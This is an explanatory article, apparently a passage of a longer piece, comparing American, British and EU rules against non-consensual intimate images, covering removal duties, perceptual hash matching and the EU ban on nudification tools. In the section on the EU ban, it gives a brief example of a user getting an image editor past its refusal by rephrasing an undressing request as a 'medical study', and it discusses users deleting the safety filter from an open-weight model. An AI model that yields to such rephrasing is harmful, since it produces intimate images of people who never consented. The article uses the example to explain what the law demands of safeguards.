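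The Act does not require platforms to publish how many removal requests they receive, how many they reject or how long they take, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge the 48-hour rule. The FTC recommends that platforms give each request a number and show victims its status, but presents this as only one way to prove compliance.

### Objections to the removal duty

Digital rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), warned before the Act passed that people would misuse it to remove lawful pictures. A platform risks a penalty if it keeps a picture up, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. Suppose a platform thinks a request has only a 5% chance of being valid. If the FTC caught every violation and imposed the maximum penalty, keeping the picture up would cost the platform about $2,650 on average (0.05 times $53,088).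 The Act sets no penalty of its own for false requests. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law, saying that nobody was treated worse online than he was.

Supporters reply that the duty covers only intimate images, and that each request needs a signature and a good-faith statement. They also point to the harm caused by delay. The Act's sponsors often told the story of a 14-year-old in Texas whose fake nudes stayed on Snapchat for about nine months, until a senator's office intervened. These limits work well against requests to remove political criticism, since a moderator can see in seconds that a picture of a clothed politician is not an intimate image. They work less well for lawful nudity, because a moderator cannot tell from a picture whether the person in it consented. An adult performer's former partner, for example, could falsely report her pictures in her name.

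Appeals would correct some of these mistakes, but the Act does not require platforms to offer them. American copyright law, which also has a system of removal requests, lets the uploader file a counter-notice and makes people who knowingly send false claims liable for damages. If the Act copied that system, a counter-notice dispute could reveal a victim's contact details to the person who posted the picture. A confidential second review by the platform would avoid this, and the Act does not prevent platforms from offering one.

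End-to-end encrypted chats are a harder problem, because the company that runs them cannot read them to search for copies. The EFF feared that the Act would push such companies to scan messages on people's phones or give up encryption. Supporters can answer that the duty begins only when somebody reports a picture, and that the Act requires "reasonable efforts" to find copies the platform already knows about. A recipient can also forward an offending message to the company. This reading is sensible, but it depends on how the FTC treats encrypted services, since the Act exempts email but not encrypted chats.

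The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which advocates for victims and campaigned for laws against such images, welcomed the new crime but thought the removal system was open to abuse and could hurt victims. It also criticised an exception that seemed to let someone publish intimate pictures of another person if the publisher appeared in them too.

### How hash matching finds copies

Hash matching lets a platform look for reposts of a picture without waiting for new requests, because its software checks every upload against the hashes of known pictures. Cryptographic hashes would miss resized or compressed copies, so platforms prefer perceptual hashes, which work like the fingerprints that reconnect a picture with its lost Content Credentials.

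A simple perceptual hash shrinks the picture to a grid of 16 by 16 grey squares and records whether each square is brighter or darker than the middle value, which gives a code of 256 ones and zeros. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions where their codes differ. PDQ, a perceptual hash that Meta published, uses a more elaborate calculation but also produces 256 bits. Meta suggests treating two pictures as a match if no more than 31 bits differ.

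Saving a picture at lower quality might change ten bits, so the copy still matches. Two unrelated pictures differ in about half of their bits, or 128. If the bits behaved like coin tosses, the chance of a false match would be

$$\sum_{k=0}^{31}\binom{256}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{256}\approx 10^{-37}.$$

Real pictures often share a layout, such as a bright face on a dark background, so false matches are more common than this, though still rare.

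Hash matching misses new fakes because the code describes the arrangement of light and dark in a picture, not who is in it. If somebody generates another picture of the student in a different room and pose, its code will be no more similar to the old one than the code of a stranger's picture would be.

Edits of the same photograph are an exception. Suppose the app changes only the student's clothes, which cover a fifth of the picture, or about 51 squares, and half of those squares switch between bright and dark. The fake then differs from her original holiday photograph by about 26 bits, few enough to count as a match. The software might catch a second fake made from that photograph, but it might also flag the harmless original.

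### Ofcom's rule for British services

StopNCII.org, run by a British charity, lets people compute a hash of an intimate picture on their own device. The picture never leaves the device, and participating companies receive only the hash. On 18 May 2026 Ofcom decided that certain services should use StopNCII.org's hash database or one at least as good (Ofcom, *Statement*, 2026).

The measure applies to services where users can share pictures. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) covers large services with a medium or high risk of intimate image abuse. It also covers smaller services at high risk if they mainly carry pornography, store and share files, or have more than 700,000 British users a month. A parallel measure covers large search engines. Services must check existing public content as well as new uploads. The measure does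 not cover private messages, so it avoids the American dispute over encryption.

Nobody at StopNCII.org sees the pictures behind its hashes, so someone could submit the hash of a campaign poster. Ofcom therefore wants services to review the first picture that matches an unverified hash. They may then remove further matches automatically if they have enough confidence in their software. They must delete hashes that turn out to be wrong, review their settings at least every six months, and have people check an appropriate share of matches. Users can also appeal, which gives British uploaders more protection than the American Act does.

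The measure took effect on 30 September. It is formally a recommendation, so a service may choose another method that also meets its duties under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports that by 26 October the regulator had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two unnamed adult sites. Several services were adopting StopNCII's system, while others had blocked British visitors instead. Blocking probably helps British victims very little, because people abroad can still see the picture and people in Britain can get around the block.

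According to Parallel Parliament (2026), a minister contrasted the measure with case-by-case removal in a statement to Parliament on 1 June. The two are better seen as complementary, because someone has to find a picture before the database can work. British law now also requires services to take down non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours.

### The EU ban on nudification tools

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained no ban on nudification. Cuatrecasas traces the ban to March 2026, when the member states and the European Parliament each added a version. By then Grok had flooded X with sexualised pictures. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that some called the ban the "Grok amendment".

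The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced. It covers sexual images of children as well as intimate images of adults without their consent. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) sums up the three prohibited acts, which are:

- putting an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of making such material;
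- putting a system on the market without reasonable safeguards against making it;
- using any AI system for the purpose of making it.

For adults, the ban covers realistic pictures, videos and recordings that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent to that particular use. A tool that makes such material with consent can stay on the market if its provider has a reliable way to collect and prove that consent. The preamble to the EU regulation excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people if no intimate parts are visible. The ban would therefore probably not cover many of the bikini pictures that started the Grok scandal, although it would cover a picture with exposed buttocks.

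A general image generator can produce nudity without being a nudification tool. The ban applies to it only if prohibited pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without significant technical changes, and if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Suppose a hosted editor blocks requests to undress a woman in a photograph but produces the nude image when a user asks for "a medical study of the same pose". A single such result might be an accident, but if the trick works repeatedly and users have reported it, the provider must fix it or risk breaking the law.

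The European Union's list of possible safeguards includes cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, limiting use, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. A provider doesn't need all of them. Its safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the pictures or make them sufficiently less likely, even when users try easy workarounds. This is a demanding standard for a company that hosts its model, as Grok's owner does.

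The standard is less clear for open-weight models. Corrective measures need only be reasonable given how the provider released the system. A regulator would also have to decide whether deleting a separate safety filter is a "significant technical modification". If it is not, relying on a filter that users can delete may be an inadequate safeguard.

The European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines for the ban, which closes on 8 January 2027 according to the Swedish report *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (Techkoll, 2026). Companies have therefore had to comply before the final guidance exists. Makers of general-purpose image generators can fairly complain about this, but websites that advertise undressing people with AI have little reason to.

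Minnesota passed a broader ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued to block it. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) calls the law far too broad and probably unconstitutional, though Masnick also thinks people should shun such apps. The EU's exceptions for consent, medical uses and well-protected general tools address part of this objection, but they lead to longer arguments about what counts as adequate protection.

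### Anonymous and foreign sellers

Soares reports in *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* that breaking the ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Euronews (2026), authorities can also take products off the EU market, and the rules apply to foreign developers who serve people in Europe. These penalties matter much less to an anonymous seller who can move the site to a new address than to a company with an office, a bank account and a reputation. Italy's data protection authority ran into this problem when it acted against the maker of Clothoff in the British Virgin Islands.

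The division of work among regulators adds to the problem, because national authorities are responsible for most small stand-alone apps. In November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. Belgium has chosen its telecoms regulator for the central role, but its parliament has not yet set a date to vote on the necessary law.

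Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites known for such material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes, and reported that one in six women members was affected. But only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual pictures that were still online. Twenty-two members appeared on "gateway" sites, which placed a link to a nudification app beside a politician's biography or portrait. A gateway site may not make any pictures itself, so it is unclear whether the ban covers it.

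Shultz and colleagues want the ban to include gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models. They also propose duties for app stores, payment companies, hosting firms and domain registrars, and they want search engines to drop every result for a site that authorities have seized. Regulating these companies is probably the most practical way to reach a seller who hides. A seller can change an app's name overnight but still needs customers to find it and pay, and the companies that help with both are much easier to identify.

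### The picture, its copies and the tool

| Rule | What it acts on | When it acts | What it mainly misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| American removal duty | a reported picture and its identical copies | after publication and a request | altered copies, other platforms, sites that ignore the law |
| Ofcom's hash matching | copies of a known picture, even slightly changed | when somebody uploads a copy | new fakes, private messages |
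| EU tool ban | the generator | before a picture exists | hidden sellers, private users, altered open-weight models |

The EU's approach, if it had worked, would have helped the student with the fake holiday photograph most, because the picture would not have existed and she would not have had to find it or sign a removal request. But the AI Act's ban on use applies only to people acting professionally, not to a classmate who downloaded an open-weight model and made the fake at home. An EU directive requires member states to punish people who make and publish such deepfakes, but they have until June 2027 to put it into national law.

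The Take It Down Act sets a fixed deadline for platforms to remove a picture that is already online. Platforms in the EU must deal with reports promptly, but Shultz and colleagues point out that neither the Digital Services Act nor the GDPR sets a number of hours. After the first removal, the victim does not have to report every copy on services that use hash matching.

Mistakes also have different effects under the three approaches. A wrongful removal affects one post and its copies, while adding an innocent picture's hash to a shared database can block that picture on every service that uses it. A company that reads the tool ban too cautiously could refuse lawful requests from all its users, such as a surgeon's request for a drawing or an artist's request for a nude, and those users would have no removed post to appeal about.
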